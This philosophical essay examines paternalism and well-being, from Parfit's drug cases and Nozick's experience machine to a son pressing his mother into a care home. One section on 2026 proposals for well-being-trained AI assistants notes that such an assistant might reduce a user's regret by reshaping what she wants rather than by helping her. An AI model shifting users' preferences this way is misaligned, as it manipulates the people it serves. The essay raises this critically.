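In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) argue that respect for people rules out basing policy on any theory of well-being, however good the theory is. Under their view, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, policy should promote whatever its intended beneficiaries see as good for them, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for Aristotelians. They write about governments, but a large charity can affect a village as much as a government can.

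They would rely on what they call personal welfare values, the things a person regards as important to how her own life goes, rather than on her preferences. Preferences change easily and may reflect poor options or a bad week. If Grace spent her last coins on beer one Saturday, that would show a preference for beer, but she might still value her daughter's schooling far more.

The policy must also be one that the beneficiaries would consent to if they were moderately well informed and reflective. Kwarciński (2019), in *On the Importance of the Philosophy of Well-being*, points out that it is unclear whether they must actually consent. If hypothetical consent is enough, the donor can say that Grace would choose therapy if she understood depression better.

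Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, argues that pragmatic subjectivism needs a theory of well-being. The first difficulty is deciding which values concern the person's own welfare. Grace wants the school fees paid, but she may want this for her daughter's sake rather than her own. To decide whether it counts toward Grace's welfare, we need some idea of what her own good includes. Haybron and Tiberius leave this as a practical question, since most policy deals with obvious values such as health and freedom from suffering. Hersch replies that all the major theories already agree about those values, so nobody needs pragmatic subjectivism to settle them.

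His second objection is that we cannot check Haybron and Tiberius's claim that people are not usually badly mistaken about their own good without a standard for when people are right about it. This objection succeeds against anyone who defers to Grace because she is probably right. But Haybron and Tiberius can also defer to her because it is her life, and that reason doesn't depend on a theory of what is good for her.

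Kwarciński objects that pragmatic subjectivism is itself a theory of well-being, because it tells policymakers to go by values instead of preferences. The waiter's example suggests that this is not quite right, but Kwarciński is more convincing about how the approach works in practice. Somebody has to decide whether to ask Grace about her mood, her satisfaction with life or the school fees, and each question favours a different view of her good. In *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy* (2012), Haybron and Tiberius admit that there is no standard way to find out what people value. They recommend including subjective well-being, perhaps alongside other values, in the main measures because so many people care about it.

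Under Hersch's own compromise, something counts towards a person's well-being only if it really happens and the person experiences and endorses it. Grace seeing her daughter finish school counts, but her daughter becoming a nurse after Grace has died does not, even though Grace may have wanted that more than anything.

### Whether people decide what makes their lives go well

A question about life satisfaction seems to avoid these problems, because Grace can answer it by any standard she likes. Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute argues in *Life satisfaction and its discontents* that, if well-being is life satisfaction, people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. In his example, a hedonist has to disagree with a struggling painter who would be happier as an accountant but firmly judges that his life goes better as a painter.

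Plant nevertheless rejects the theory. If a person's judgement of her life determines how well it is going, then anyone who wants a perfect life need only judge that she has one, even for an irrelevant reason, such as that two is a prime number. Governments could also stop trying to make people healthier or richer and instead encourage them to think better of their circumstances. Plant also objects that a dog cannot judge its life as a whole, so on this theory setting it on fire would not make its life go worse.

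The objection about dogs seems decisive against the theory as a complete account of well-being. The first objection is weaker, because people cannot usually make themselves believe something just by deciding to. If Grace thinks her life is going badly, she can say "10" to an interviewer, but she will still think so. Plant would reply that a theory has to give the right answer even about someone who could change her judgement at will.

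The question is still useful to people who reject the theory. Plant suspects that happiness measures come closer to what matters, but he thinks life satisfaction is worth measuring because it is easy to ask about, lets people apply their own standards and probably tracks well-being on most theories. Life satisfaction tracks well-being badly, though, if people have learned to expect very little.

### Preferences shaped by poverty

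The Indian economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows in India tended to be particularly deprived, yet only 2.5% of those surveyed said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with almost half of the widowers. Sen argued that people who have gone without for long enough may stop complaining, and even stop wanting what they cannot have.

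Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, described women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation as bad and changeable. She also wrote about Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Jayamma earned less than men did and had no prospect of promotion, and she accepted this as the way things were.

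Preferences like these are a problem for both of the donor's measures. Sen's widows might have rated their lives fairly well while going hungry, in which case giving them food would have produced few WELLBYs. Cash has the same problem, because a woman who thinks her own health hardly matters may spend the money on everyone else. But the idea of adaptation is easy to abuse. If a helper believes Grace when she complains but puts it down to adaptation when she says she is content, he can justify any programme he likes.

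Nussbaum saw this danger and, in a passage that Kwarciński quotes, calls it "Platonism" to treat what people want as basically irrelevant because their desires are so unreliable. She wanted governments to secure ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, and leave people free to choose whether to use them. Sen declined to fix a complete list and preferred to leave that to public discussion.

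The philosopher Serene Khader gives a more practical answer in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She treats a person's preference as suspect only if it conflicts with their basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and they would probably give it up after thinking it over and seeing better conditions. Khader does not conclude that the person lacks autonomy or that their other values are unsound. She wants aid workers who suspect a preference to talk to the person, and then to plan any change with them.

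Suppose Grace eats last and least at home. An aid worker might assume she thinks she deserves less food, but when he asks, she might say that her brother-in-law owns the house and that eating first would start a quarrel she can't risk. In that case, she values her health and is choosing the best option she has. A lecture on self-respect would be useless, but an income of her own might help a great deal. If she says instead that women need less food, he can tell her what he knows about nutrition and ask what she wants for her daughter.

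Khader's method still needs some account of basic flourishing, so Hersch's objection still applies. But the method uses that account to decide what to ask about, and Grace can show that the suspicion was mistaken. In practice, she may also agree with the aid worker because he controls the money. He could give her the cash first and talk about therapy afterwards, when she has less to lose by disagreeing.

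## A drug that makes a person glad to have been drugged

Grace may agree with an aid worker because he controls the money, but he cannot make her want what he is offering. Suppose a helper could change what a person wants, and the fisherman's daughter, instead of selling her father's boat, puts a drug in his tea. By the next morning he has lost all interest in the sea and wants to spend his days gardening. He is happier than before, and when she tells him what she did, he thanks her.

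### Adding up satisfied desires

In Parfit's example of an addictive drug, the person who takes it craves it every day and always gets it. The craving hurts only if it goes unmet for an hour, which never happens. Parfit uses the example against what he calls summative theories, which add up a person's desires, counting each satisfied desire as positive and each unsatisfied one as negative, weighted by its strength.

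Suppose that you satisfy a craving of strength 9 each morning. You also wish every day that you weren't addicted, but only with a strength of 3, because the addiction causes you little trouble beyond having to remember your supplies. The drug then adds 9 − 3 = 6 a day, or 87,600 over 40 years, although the rest of your life is unchanged. If the craving were twice as strong, whoever addicted you would, by this count, have done you two and a half times as much good.

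Parfit rejects the obvious repair, which is to ignore any desire that a person would rather not have. He objects that someone in agony wants the agony to stop and would also rather not have that desire, since a state he didn't mind would not be painful. If we ignored the desire, we would have to conclude that agony was not bad for him.

Parfit therefore counts only global desires, those about one's life as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict, and you already took all those mornings into account in forming that preference, so there is no reason to count them again. The same restriction helps in a case without drugs. An endless life that was barely worth living would eventually contain more satisfied desires than fifty excellent years, but Parfit does not believe it would be the better life.

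### Changing the preference about the whole life

This answer works because Parfit's addict would prefer not to be addicted whether or not he gets the drug. But the fisherman's preferences about his life as a whole conflict, because he prefers a life at sea before he drinks the tea and prefers the garden afterwards.

Parfit's way of dealing with such conflicts favours the daughter. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, neither of which he would regret. If we went only by the preference he ended up with, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. So he also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares how strong they are. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading the play is better for him. This method is sensible when nobody has tampered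 with his preferences. Applied to the father, it implies that the drug was good for him as long as it made him gladder about the garden than he would have been about the sea, which a chemist could ensure by raising the dose.

The old man's son could also slip him an antidote. The old man would then go back to sea and be grateful for the rescue. He would thank whichever of his children had drugged him last, so we cannot use his thanks to decide which of them did him good.

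### The experience machine without consent

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which you would connect for life and forget having done so. Others could connect too, so you would not need to stay out to help them. Nozick thought we should refuse, and for decades philosophers treated his thought experiment as a decisive objection to hedonism. If hedonism were true, it would be hard to see why anyone would refuse the machine for their own sake.

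Nozick asked whether people would choose to connect to an experience machine. Suppose instead that the daughter offers her father the machine, he refuses, and she connects him while he is asleep. In the simulation he goes out every morning in a boat that cannot sink, catches more than he used to, and is content. Unlike the drug, which took away his love of the sea and gave him a real garden, the machine leaves that love alone but gives him only the illusion of fishing. A hedonist has to count both as improvements. Most desire theorists can object to the machine, because the father wants to fish and is not fishing, but they find the drug harder to criticise.

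His contentment in the machine does not show that he approves of what his daughter did, because he does not know she did it. To find out whether he approves, she would have to interrupt the program, tell him where he is, and ask whether he wants to stay. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked American students nearly the same question.

### Surveys about the machine

De Brigard asked students to imagine learning from a reliable source that they had been living in an experience machine, and to decide whether to leave it. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, and when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to remain as they are. If people want to stay wherever they already are, their refusal to enter the machine may have little to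 do with valuing reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation and adds that people may be averse to risk.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 students preferred reality when given Nozick's original scenario. Weijers also wrote a version about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in the machine and enjoyed that half far more. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) again asked people about themselves, and told some of them that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own.

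| Version | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's, for oneself (Weijers) | 16% |
| Already inside, with a prison outside (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Already inside, with wealth in Monaco outside (De Brigard) | 50% |
| For Boris, who would enjoy the machine more (Weijers) | 55% |
| For Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 10% |
| For oneself, 2019 (Weijers) | 42% |
| For oneself, with family and friends in their own machines, 2019 (Weijers) | 68% |

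De Brigard's groups had at most 24 students each, so the true figure for Monaco could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The prison result is also a poor test of whether people value reality, since hardly anyone wants to go to prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the prison result when it reports that 13% of students in De Brigard's study chose reality.

Basil Smith, another philosopher, thinks that what looks like bias may be a reasonable wish to keep what one loves. People would lose their real friends by entering the machine, and those already inside would lose every friend they seem to have if they left. The 2019 figures support him, since the share choosing the machine rose by 26 percentage points once family and friends were out of reach anyway. Weijers also attributes only 12 points of the difference between Nozick's version and his own story about Boris to neutralising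 the status quo, and the rest to asking about a stranger and removing other distractions.

Rowland's result suggests most people care about reality as well as pleasure, though many would give up reality for a much more enjoyable life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This is a fair criticism of the design, but Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

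People seem more willing to change their moods than to live in a simulated world. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill that makes life feel better without changing what the user perceives, the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. But the participants were choosing for themselves, and none of the surveys covered giving the pill to someone who had refused it.

If the daughter dismisses her father's refusal of the machine as status quo bias, she cannot then rely on his approval once he is inside, because the same bias would make him choose to stay. If Smith is right that people refuse because of their attachments, his refusal comes from what he has arranged his life around.

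### Approval that the treatment produced

We might try to handle such cases with a rule that approval counts only if the intervention did not produce it. Neither the father's thanks nor his decision to stay in the machine would then count.

The rule is too strict, because many good things also change what people value. A girl whose parents make her take violin lessons may love the violin at 20 because of those lessons. A man who rarely leaves his flat may come out of therapy valuing company that he used to despise. Parents are usually glad they had their children, but they could not have come to love them without having them. Even in Mill's bridge example, the man we hold back may approve because we told him the bridge was damaged. If we ignored all approval of this kind, we would ignore most people who had learned something from what others did to them.

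A person's approval is evidence that an intervention was good for him only if he would have been less likely to approve had it been bad for him. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the violin lessons were good for the girl, and that 80% of pupils who benefit from lessons end up glad of them, compared with 20% of those who do not. If she is glad, the chance that the lessons were good for her rises to 80%. The drug makes everyone glad whatever it has done to them, so if we also start at 50% for the father, his gladness leaves the chance unchanged.

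By this test, Cowart's later happiness is much better evidence than the father's, because years of blindness could easily have left Cowart miserable. Parents' gladness at having had children is weaker evidence than it seems. A mother whose career and marriage collapsed after she had a child may still say she is glad she had the child, because saying otherwise would feel like wishing the child away.

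The test assumes that we can distinguish being better off from approving. Supporters of the life-satisfaction theory can't, so they have to accept that the drug helped. That seems to me a good reason to reject the theory rather than to allow the drug. Asking whether the person still approves after learning how the approval came about doesn't rule out the drug. People often stop approving when they discover that someone lied to them, but the father knows about the tea and is still grateful, because the drug made him glad about that too.

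### Deciding for a self who does not exist yet

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses people who choose this kind of change for themselves. In one of her examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have already become vampires say that they love it and that you cannot understand what it is like until you try. They are sincere, but they are judging by tastes they acquired when they became vampires. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar in important ways, because people cannot know in advance what it will be like for them, and it may change what they care about most. She suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover who they will become. A woman can become a mother for that reason, but the daughter cannot use it to justify drugging her father, who has no wish to discover what he would be like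 as a gardener.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such decisions should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose, leaving past selves aside, that the father's present self rates the drugged life at −6 compared with carrying on at sea, and his drugged self would rate it at +9. If w is the weight on the drugged self, the average is 9w − 6(1 − w), which is positive when w is more than 40%. If a stronger dose raised the later rating to +30, a weight of 17% would be enough. Pettigrew is writing about people who decide for themselves, and some averaging seems reasonable for them, since most of us expect to change and want to be fair to the people we will become. But the daughter would be choosing the weights for someone else, and she would be creating the self whose rating makes the average positive.

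Another approach is to give no credit for new desires. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would make him abandon his spouse Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and want only such things as mindless work and watching television. If he took it, more of his desires would be satisfied over his lifetime. John Rawls called people who would trade any loyalty for more overall satisfaction "bare persons". Brian Barry and Krister Bykvist, among others, have explored views on which it is good to satisfy people's preferences, but not to create extra preferences in order to satisfy them. One version counts only the desires that someone already has or would have whatever we did. On that version, the father's drug harms him, because it frustrates his love of the sea, and his new love of the garden doesn't count in the drug's favor.

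This seems right for a man of 78 but less plausible for a child. The violinist did not love music before her lessons, so on this view creating that love did her no good in itself. The lessons might still satisfy some wish she would have had anyway, such as to be good at something. Someone is bound to shape a child's desires, and her parents have to consider what she might come to care about. The fisherman already has a way of living, and to replace it his daughter needs a reason he could recognise.

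Once he has drunk the tea, though, his new desires are real. Hawkins holds that what is good for someone depends on how he currently responds, which sensibly implies that the daughter should let him have his garden the next day. Forcing the antidote on him would repeat what she did, even if he thanked her again.

### AI assistants trained for long-term well-being

Several papers from 2026 propose training AI assistants to improve people's lives in the long run. Companies often train assistants on which reply people prefer at the time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that this encourages flattery. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained on later outcomes, such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. The user would choose whether the assistant acted as a concierge, a collaborator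 or a coach. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, also want training to account for effects that build up over months and years. They raise the problem of paternalism but don't settle it. To guard against it, Anderson and colleagues would let users see brief reasons when the assistant disagrees with them, overrule it, and leave the mode. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want these audited too. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise an assistant to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others set those goals.

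This is a good answer at first, because someone who asks for a coach has consented to being challenged. It is weaker once the assistant has changed what the user wants. Denton and colleagues cite research in which people's view of themselves drifted towards a chatbot's personality without their noticing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to disregard her earlier requests and help her order fast food. She endorses the influence that led her to eat unhealthily without guilt, so although she could override the assistant, she no longer wants to. Training on later regret may encourage such influence, because an assistant can reduce regret either by helping people do better or by changing what they regret.

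A conversation is much less powerful than the drug, and users can argue with it, talk to their friends or stop. Relying only on immediate approval would change people too, since Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that flattering assistants make users more dependent. An assistant also should not simply hold people to the values they started with. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns, with reference to Paul, that this could prevent experiences through which they would grow. Opt-in and override therefore answer the charge of paternalism only while users can still notice and question how they are changing. A woman might opt in because she wants to argue less with her teenage son, and six months later hardly see him and not mind. If the company asked her then, she would report no regret, and her answer would be counted as a success in training.

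## Checks on a claim to be acting for someone's good

A person's gratitude is weak evidence that help was good for her if the help would have made her grateful whatever else it did to her. It is better to test a helper's claim before he acts on it. Seven checks can help, though a determined helper could evade any one of them.

Suppose Irene is 84, has full decision-making capacity, and lives alone in the house she has had for fifty years. She has fallen four times in the past year and has just broken her wrist. Her son Martin wants her to move into a care home, and she wants to stay. He first tells her she would be in less pain there, because staff would manage her medicines and she would have no stairs to climb. Her doctor agrees that she would be in less pain for the next three months, while her wrist heals, but expects that sitting for most of the day would make her hips worse after that.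 Martin stops mentioning pain and says she will be happier in the care home once she has made friends.

All the figures in this example are invented. Moving would reduce Irene's pain by 2 points a month for three months, then increase it by half a point a month. It would make her less happy by 3 points a month for nine months, then happier by 1 point a month. Her chance of a serious injury from a fall is 20% a year at home and would be 14% in the care home. The totals for moving, compared with staying, are:

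| | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief (points) | +6 | +1.5 | −4.5 | −16.5 |
| Happiness (points) | −9 | −24 | −12 | +12 |
| Fall in the chance of serious injury (percentage points) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

### 1. Write the claim down first

Martin switched from talking about Irene's pain over the next few months to talking about her happiness in the distant future, so he changed both what he was measuring and the period he was considering. As with the two interventions at the start, no single period supports both claims. Moving reduces Irene's total pain only if we stop counting before month 15, and it increases her total happiness only if she lives for more than three years afterwards.

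Before speaking to the doctor, he could have written down what he was measuring, over what period, whose judgement would count, and what result would change his mind. "Less pain over the next two years, by her own ratings" would have been enough. The result for pain over two years is −4.5, so he would have had to admit that his argument had failed before he could offer another.

This check reveals a change of measure that might otherwise be mistaken for a new argument. It fails if Martin already knows roughly how the figures will come out and picks his measure accordingly, or if he writes something as vague as "a better quality of life". If he later learns something that gives him a good reason to change the measure, he should say so and report the result on the old measure too.

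### 2. Recompute with other measures and horizons

Recalculating shows how much a claim depends on the helper's choices. Judged by either pain or happiness, moving is better over some periods and staying is better over others, so neither measure supports an unqualified claim that Irene would be better off in the home. Moving lowers the risk of injury over every period, so this was Martin's best argument, although he had not made it.

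Anyone who wants to block a plan can abuse this check, because nearly every plan looks bad on some measure over some period. Martin also cannot work out from the table how much a serious injury matters compared with nine unhappy months, because that depends on what Irene cares about.

### 3. Get her own account of how she wants to live

Irene says she wants to get up when she likes, open her own front door and feed the birds. She would accept a shorter life in exchange. She is afraid of lying on the floor all night with nobody knowing, as she did in November. None of Martin's measures included that.

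An account like this can show that the helper has been measuring the wrong thing. But Irene may say what her son wants to hear if he is in the room, so somebody else should ask her alone, much as the judge went to see Mr B in hospital. She may also be mistaken about a fact, such as whether the home allows visitors in the evening. People can also ask for an account and then ignore it. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study of several hospitals in which the orders in patients' records matched the patients' expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time.

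If a stroke left Irene unable to communicate, doctors in most American states would ask a surrogate, probably Martin, to decide as she would have. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right about hypothetical treatment decisions 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve their accuracy.

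Percentages like this can make surrogates look more accurate than they are. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug in 96% of 200 cases. But 195 of the patients wanted it, so someone who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug.

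Relatives also tend to think they know more than they do. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared what 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. More than 80% thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well. But 42% were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner, which is not much better than chance. Martin may be no better at guessing where his mother wants to live.

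Studies have not settled whether discussing a patient's wishes helps a surrogate predict them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, contrary to the overall finding of the 2006 review. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 58 pairs from a Portuguese palliative care service to discuss the patient's wishes with a doctor or to have a consultation about symptoms. A month later, agreement had improved on 8 of 12 questions in the first group and 3 of 12 in the second. None of the improvements was statistically significant, but with 29 pairs in each group, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect.

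Some surrogates may misjudge what a patient would choose because they are considering the patient's well-being or their own wishes instead. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* cites a study, mostly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed that they should respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. If Irene had a stroke and Martin decided for her, he might well return to the arguments about pain and happiness that she had rejected.

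### Predicting her choice statistically

If relatives are wrong about a third of the time, a computer might predict a patient's choices just as well from what similar patients want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a very simple version of this idea, based on American surveys. Their rule assumed that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule predicted 78.5% of patients' choices correctly, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios.

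Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than most. The rule also treats all patients alike, so it is wrong about anyone who would want to be kept alive in a permanent coma. Shalowitz and colleagues expected a version using the patient's age, sex, religion and other characteristics to be more accurate than relatives. They suggested that doctors could show the prediction to the family or use it instead of asking them, or that people could choose between the two methods in an advance directive.

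*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the idea of predictors. The other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Some interviewees worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made, which would mean that even a perfectly accurate predictor would not settle what to do.

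A statistical prediction could also repeat the mistake of the economists who judged one smoker by another's habits. If 70% of women like Irene would choose to stay at home (an invented figure), Irene could still be among the other 30%. The prediction improves on the economists' method in one respect, because it aims at what patients say they want and researchers can test it against their answers. It may be useful if Irene has left no evidence of her wishes. But while she can say what she wants, nobody needs to estimate it from other people, and a clear statement she made before the stroke should count for more than the estimate.

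### 4. Reverse the result

Martin should ask himself whether he would still accept his reason for moving his mother if it favoured leaving her alone. The doctor told him that the move would make her pain worse in the end, and he still wanted her to move, so pain was not his reason. His actual response to contrary evidence is a better test than what he says he would do, because he could sincerely believe that he would change his mind and be wrong.

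The same check applies to Irene's capacity to decide. If she had agreed to the move, Martin would hardly have asked a doctor to assess her, so he should not ask for an assessment merely because she refused.

This check finds reasons the helper gives that play no part in the decision. It does not detect a helper who consistently applies the wrong standard, such as a son who has always put safety first when his mother cares more about living in her own home.

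### 5. Discount approval that the move would itself produce

Suppose the care home's brochure says that 90% of residents surveyed a year after arriving are glad they moved. If 100 people moved in and 30 of them died or left within the year, only 63 of the original 100 said they were glad. Many of those 63 had sold their houses. Someone with nowhere to go back to has a strong reason to make the best of where she is, so her answer is weaker evidence of whether the move was good for her.

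Martin should give more weight to the opinions of residents who kept their houses and could have gone back. But he shouldn't ignore everyone whose opinion changed after they moved in, because some of them will have discovered that they like having company at breakfast. If he discounted all such approval, he would rule out anything Irene might learn by trying the home, and would favour her staying in her own house whatever the home was like.

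### 6. Look for a way to remove the harm and leave the choice

Cowart agreed to the operation on his hand once the director promised him pain relief, and there may also be a solution for Irene that nobody has tried. A bed downstairs, a rail by the bath, an alarm pendant and a change of tablets might cut her risk of serious injury from 20% a year to 15%, compared with 14% in the care home. With the pendant, she could also call for help after a fall instead of lying on the floor all night. Martin would then have to justify the move by the one-point difference in risk, or by something else.

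This check detects a helper who presents only two options when there are others. It fails if the changes do not work, or if they restrict the same freedom in another way. Irene might prefer the care home to a house with a camera in every room. The changes may also depend on Martin driving over three times a week. If he is exhausted, he can say so, and his mother may well take it into account, but he should then stop claiming the move is only for her benefit.

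In psychiatry, a joint crisis plan is meant to prevent forced treatment. The patient and her care team agree on the warning signs of a relapse and on the treatment she would prefer in a crisis. Henderson, Flood and colleagues tested these plans on 160 people in southern England in *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry*, and *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports that the plans significantly reduced compulsory admissions. A later English trial with 569 people did not confirm the result. *Clinical outcomes of joint crisis plans* reports that 18% of people with a plan in that trial had a compulsory admission, compared with 20% of those without one. The odds were 10% lower with a plan, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 42% lower to 39% higher.

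One possible explanation is that some clinicians took little part in the larger trial. *Advance decision-making in mental health* describes why clinicians have been reluctant to use joint crisis plans. Some thought they already shared decisions with their patients, and some doubted that patients would make realistic choices. Staff who do not believe in a plan are unlikely to look at it during a crisis.

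A French trial had better results. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports on 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all had a compulsory admission in the previous year. The researchers offered half of them help in writing an advance directive. The help came from a peer worker, someone with experience of mental illness whose job is to support others. Over the next year, 27% of those offered help had a compulsory admission, compared with 40% of the control group. The shares who went into hospital at all, voluntarily or not, were much closer, at 36% and 40%. The help therefore seems mainly to have led more people to agree to go in.

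Only 55% of the people offered help completed a directive, and staff followed a directive in a crisis for just 22 of them. The difference in compulsory admissions between the two groups was equivalent to about 25 people, which is more than 22, so talking to a peer worker may have helped as well as the document. The group offered help also reported fewer symptoms and feeling more empowered, but its quality of life was not significantly better, and about a third of all participants missed the final interview. Supporters and sceptics could each pick from these results to suit their view, but the result for compulsory admissions deserves more weight because the researchers had named it as their main outcome in advance.

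Tinland and colleagues also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of five earlier trials, which found that advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission by 25%. Crisis plans probably prevent some forced admissions, but the benefit depends on people having time to make and use them. Johnson and Lobban (2025), in *Feasibility testing and preliminary trial of a crisis planning and monitoring intervention*, report that 66% of people offered a more intensive version attended at least three sessions and made some kind of plan. The Mental Elf's *Can crisis planning reduce repeat sectioning?* reports that 74% of the intervention group and 68% of those receiving usual care avoided another detention, but the trial had only 80 participants and the difference could easily be due to chance.

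### 7. Decide who can end the discussion

Martin could pass every other check and still wear his mother down by raising the subject each Sunday. They could agree to discuss it twice more, after which Irene can end the matter by saying no. He could reopen it only if something important changed, such as another broken bone. Without such a rule, the discussion is likely to continue until she agrees, as Cowart feared would happen if doctors were given more time.

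Irene should also have an advocate who does not depend on Martin or the care home. The advocate makes sure that Irene has the facts and that others hear what she wants. This protects her from pressure she may not recognise or may be too tired to resist. This safeguard fails if the advocate starts deciding what is best for her, because she would then have to contend with a second helper doing the same.

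A check fails if someone else can overrule the person it protects whenever he thinks that would be good for her. *The Content of Psychiatric Advance Directives* reports that in many places, including American states and parts of Australia, mental health professionals can override a patient's directive when they think this is in the patient's medical best interest. In Germany, they must still honour specific refusals of treatment in a valid directive. A directive that a doctor can override on these grounds gives the patient little protection if the doctor is wrong about what is good for her.

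The evidence on who should help the patient is mixed. Tinland and colleagues used peer workers because they thought clinicians put more pressure on patients than they realise. Peers also seem to persuade about as many people to write directives as clinicians do, according to *Advance decision-making in mental health*. But earlier trials in which researchers or patient advocates helped write the plans had weaker results than trials in which health professionals did. Perhaps plans work better when the people who must carry them out help write them. If so, Irene's advocate should see her alone first and then bring in her doctor.

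*Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviews 140 articles on helping people with mental illness take part in planning their treatment. Its results for depression show why control groups matter. All three studies that compared patients before and after the intervention found a significant improvement, but none of the six with a control group found a significant difference between the groups. In three of those six, both groups got better. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, so many would have improved anyway.

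Of the seven studies that compared quality of life with a control group, one found that support improved it and six found no significant difference. The studies tested many different kinds of support, so they do not show what an independent advocate would achieve. Even if studies of advocates found no improvement in quality of life, that would not be a good reason to deny Irene one. If she makes the decision herself, she gains something she cares about even if she ends up no happier, and a quality-of-life score may not measure it.

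### If the son is right

Now suppose Irene has dizzy spells that changes to her tablets haven't stopped, and she keeps forgetting to wear the pendant. Even with the rail and the bed downstairs, her chance of a serious injury at home is 35% a year. Over two years, her chance is 58% at home and 26% in the care home. These figures are invented too.

This time, before he knows the results, Martin writes down that he will go by serious injuries over two years and what his mother thinks after a trial stay. The advocate sees Irene alone. Irene says she would mind leaving the house much less than spending another night on the floor, but she will not give up her dog, and she assumes no care home would take him. The advocate finds out that this home would take the dog.

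Irene tries the home for two months, while Martin keeps her house ready and promises to drive her back whenever she asks. Four in ten people who try the home on these terms return to their own houses. Irene decides to stay, which is reasonably good evidence that the move suits her, because she could have disliked the home and gone back to her house. Martin was right about the move and did not have to override her, because she had been wrong about the dog rather than about what mattered to her.

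If she had asked to leave after a week, Martin would still have been right about the injury figures, but he would have had to drive her home.
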